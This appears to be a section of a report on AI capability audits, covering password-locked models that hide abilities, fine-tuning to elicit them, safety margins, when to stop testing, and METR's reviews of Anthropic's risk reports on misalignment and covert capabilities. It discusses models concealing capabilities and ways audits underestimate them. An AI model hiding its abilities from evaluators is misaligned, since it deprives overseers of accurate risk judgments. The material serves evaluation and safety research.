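In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by trying to recover models' hidden abilities without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover them fully. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even those behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, still often worked.

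Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover with a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when the password is missing. Good prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever auditors can do it.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which ability they were looking for and could get good demonstrations of it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons why fine-tuning might fail. A model may do a task best in a way no human would, so training it to copy people could make it worse. It may also need more examples than the auditors have. If a problem is so hard that nobody can write a correct solution, the auditors have no demonstrations to train the model on.

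Fine-tuning can also make auditors overestimate what a model could already do, because it can teach the model something new. This doesn't matter much if attackers could do the same training, since the danger is the same whether they find an ability or create it. The training is often cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000.

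OpenAI used fine-tuning in this way before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the work that month in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security exercises with coding tools. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biological capabilities that other open models already offered.

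This is a much better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. METR, an outside group, also reviewed the method and published a summary in October 2025. The test's main weakness is that it relies on a comparison with o3. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss too. OpenAI also can't take the weights back, so its conclusion has to remain true whatever new methods people invent while copies exist.

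### How large a safety margin should be

No test can include methods that nobody has invented yet. METR's protocol allows for them by adjusting a model's score upwards before comparing it with the danger threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered hazardous. Both proposals require an estimate of how much new methods might raise the score.

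Suppose an audit measures 0.05 on a test where 0.5 would be dangerous. The model seems to be safely below the line, at a tenth of it. If later tools multiply the score by twenty, it reaches 0.05 × 20 = 1.00, twice the danger line. To guard against this, the auditors should have approved the model only if it scored below

0.5 / 20 = 0.025.

Auditors who applied a fivefold margin to a measured score of 0.05 would have expected at most 0.25 and approved the system. These numbers are realistic, because Meta reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo on its buffer-overflow tests, and Naptime raised that score to 1.00 with 20 attempts.

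A rule that always multiplies the score by twenty would not work for a model that scores zero, because the result would still be zero and the model would pass with any multiplier. But a model that fails all of 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, which the rule would raise to 60%.

A score near zero is even less informative on a task with many steps, for the same reason that GPT-3-era scores on multi-step problems looked flat. On a ten-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 93% makes the model nearly 500 times as likely to complete the whole task, far more than a twentyfold margin allows for. Auditors can anticipate such a jump only if they score each step as well as the finished task.

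Multiplying a score of 0.30 by twenty gives 6.00, which is impossible on a test where the maximum is 1. One way to avoid this is to multiply the odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a score of 0.05, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by twenty gives odds of about 1.05, which correspond to a score of 1.05 / 2.05, or about 0.51. The table compares the methods.

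| Measured score | Score × 5 | Score × 20 | Odds × 20, converted to a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 (impossible) | 6.00 (impossible) | 0.90 |

Using odds solves the problem for scores near the top but not for scores of zero. It also doesn't settle which factor to use, because gains depend on how good the first set-up was. METR measured this in 2024 with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a server or answering hard science questions. In a simple scaffold, the model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the gain over 30% wasn't statistically significant.

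The score rose sixfold in the first stage and by less than 30% in the second. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically better. It listed reasons for doubt, including that it lacked full access to GPT-4's weights and had left out several obvious techniques.

An auditor who applied the smaller factor to Meta's result would have predicted a score of about 0.06 with better tools, but Naptime scored 0.71 with a single attempt. This is consistent with METR's result, because METR's simple scaffold already let the model run code and Meta's prompt did not. But it shows that a margin taken from one set-up can be useless for another. Researchers have also tried to forecast how much later enhancements will add, though Eli and Joel warned that the attempt they published in 2024 contained a lot of guesswork.

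Auditors could set the margin better by testing last year's model with this year's methods. If the original audit gave it 0.10 and it now scores 0.40, the margin for the new model needs to allow for at least a similar rise. METR similarly suggests that auditors later check their projections against what the model turned out to do.

Auditors can also use harder tasks to keep models from reaching the maximum score. METR's protocol groups tasks by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to over a hundred hours, and converts a model's success rates into a single task length. A model that does nearly all the tasks under 15 minutes, half of those taking one to four hours, and almost none of the longer ones might score 1.7 hours. This scale has no fixed maximum, but auditors still need tasks that the model fails.

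Auditors are running out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limit. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on trends, partly on information from Anthropic, and partly on weaknesses it saw during testing, such as misreading subtle instructions. When a test can't find a model's limit, auditors have no reliable score to add a margin to.

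### When to stop testing

Auditors can always try one more prompt, so they need a rule for when to stop. They can stop once the model succeeds at a level above the danger threshold. If it keeps failing, it is sensible to stop once they have used as many resources as a plausible attacker could.

The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to compare types of attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computers. A lone beginner with a chatbot may not know how to build a scaffold, while a government that has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model. But auditors should be careful about relying on a beginner's lack of skill, because anyone can copy the phrase used in step-by-step prompting, even though it took ingenuity to discover.

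Under METR's protocol, the computing budget for each task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the work. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, that is $1,600. A determined attacker might spend far more, since a single success may be enough, whereas auditors have to pay for every task in the test.

Auditors can reduce the cost by testing at several smaller budgets and projecting the results. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of tasks at $100 each, and its success rate rises by 5 percentage points whenever the budget doubles, a steady rise like the one AISI found in hacking tasks. After six doublings, the budget is $6,400 and the success rate is 50%, the danger line in the example above. Testing 70 tasks at that budget would cost $448,000. Testing them at $50, $100 and $200 would cost $24,500 and might reveal the same trend. The trend could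 change at higher budgets, so they should also run a few tasks at the full $6,400.

Auditors can stop testing if the projected score, including the margin, stays below the threshold at the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford. If they run out of money before they can show this, the result is inconclusive. For example, if an audit stops at $100 a task because the grant has run out, its result reflects the size of the grant as much as the model's ability.

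The limit also depends on how a company releases the model. A company that offers the model as an online service can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model if somebody finds a dangerous method. It can do none of this once it releases the weights, so auditors have to allow for a longer period of improvement and more fine-tuning.

### Repeat tests and what companies have promised

An audit is valid only for the methods the auditors allowed for, so it should expire. If a new scaffold greatly improves results on ordinary programming, auditors should repeat the hacking tests with it, even if the model's weights haven't changed. They can do this only if the first report recorded the full configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor found that academic papers rarely do, and they cite evidence that companies are becoming less open. On an index of how much AI developers disclose about their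 models, the average score fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions.

Auditors could also publish their plans before they begin. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. In an audit, a registered plan would make it harder to change the threshold for danger, or to stop looking for better prompts, after seeing a convenient result.

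The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes several of these ideas. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could do, and to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. For their most capable models, they have to update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. That is probably wise because gains vary so much, but it lets each company choose a margin that its model can pass.

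In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. It planned to use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic thereby recognised that an existing model can become more dangerous as elicitation improves.

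A promise to test well is worth less if the company can ignore the result. Anthropic has since adopted a third version of its policy, which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised for dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when tests are this imprecise, but it also means outsiders can't tell in advance how the company would respond to a bad result.

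### Objections to stronger audits

No amount of testing can prove that an ability is absent, but a decision to release a model doesn't require proof. In the earlier example, after the model failed one strong test, there was still about a 9% chance that it had the ability. If it also fails an independent test of the same strength, such as fine-tuning, the chance falls to about 1%. In practice, the two tests will sometimes miss an ability for the same reason, so the true chance will be higher than 1%.

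A claim that a model can't do something is also more secure when the model is weak at everything. METR suggested in 2024 that a model that scored below one hour on its scale of task length was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in training. Such a model would need several large improvements to become dangerous. AISI estimates that the best current models can do hacking tasks that take an expert 14 hours, so this argument is harder to make for them.

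A more practical objection is that stronger tests take money and time. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. That is a lot for a university but not for a company that spends far more on training. The delay may be a bigger drawback than the expense, particularly if the model would be useful in medicine or would help people repair software. Auditors can save time by reserving the full procedure for models that could plausibly be dangerous. They should choose those models by general ability or training compute, because a quick test for a dangerous ability could miss that ability.

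A third objection is that a high score may not mean real harm. The Active Site trial supports this, since the models that did well on virology questions gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the laboratory work. Large safety margins make the problem worse, because auditors then treat a model as dangerous based on a score it hasn't reached, on a test that may exaggerate the danger.

METR's protocol treats the line as an early warning. A company whose model crosses it would often do best to pause and develop more realistic tests, instead of taking expensive precautions against a danger that may not exist. This seems right, but METR also recognizes that a company that has just failed a test has a strong reason to design an easier one, and could excuse it by calling it more realistic. Independent experts should therefore check both the new test and its results.

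### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers its models posed. The report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The term broadly means abilities to act without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among the limitations of its argument.

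In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

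The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions after its feedback. Their main reason for reassurance is limited ability, although METR had been unable to find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities four months earlier. The two findings are compatible because METR's tasks in June measured software and research skills, not acting covertly. Still, the judgment that risk was low depended most on a claim of limited ability, and such claims have often been wrong.

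A second review, published in November, covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond people's control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already examined an earlier Anthropic report on this subject, from February 2026, and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models scored too high on its best task-based tests of research ability for those tests to be of much further use.

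For the November review, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both conclusions can be true because a company sets such a threshold below the point of danger to give itself time to act. It loses that time if its tests can't show when a model has crossed the threshold.
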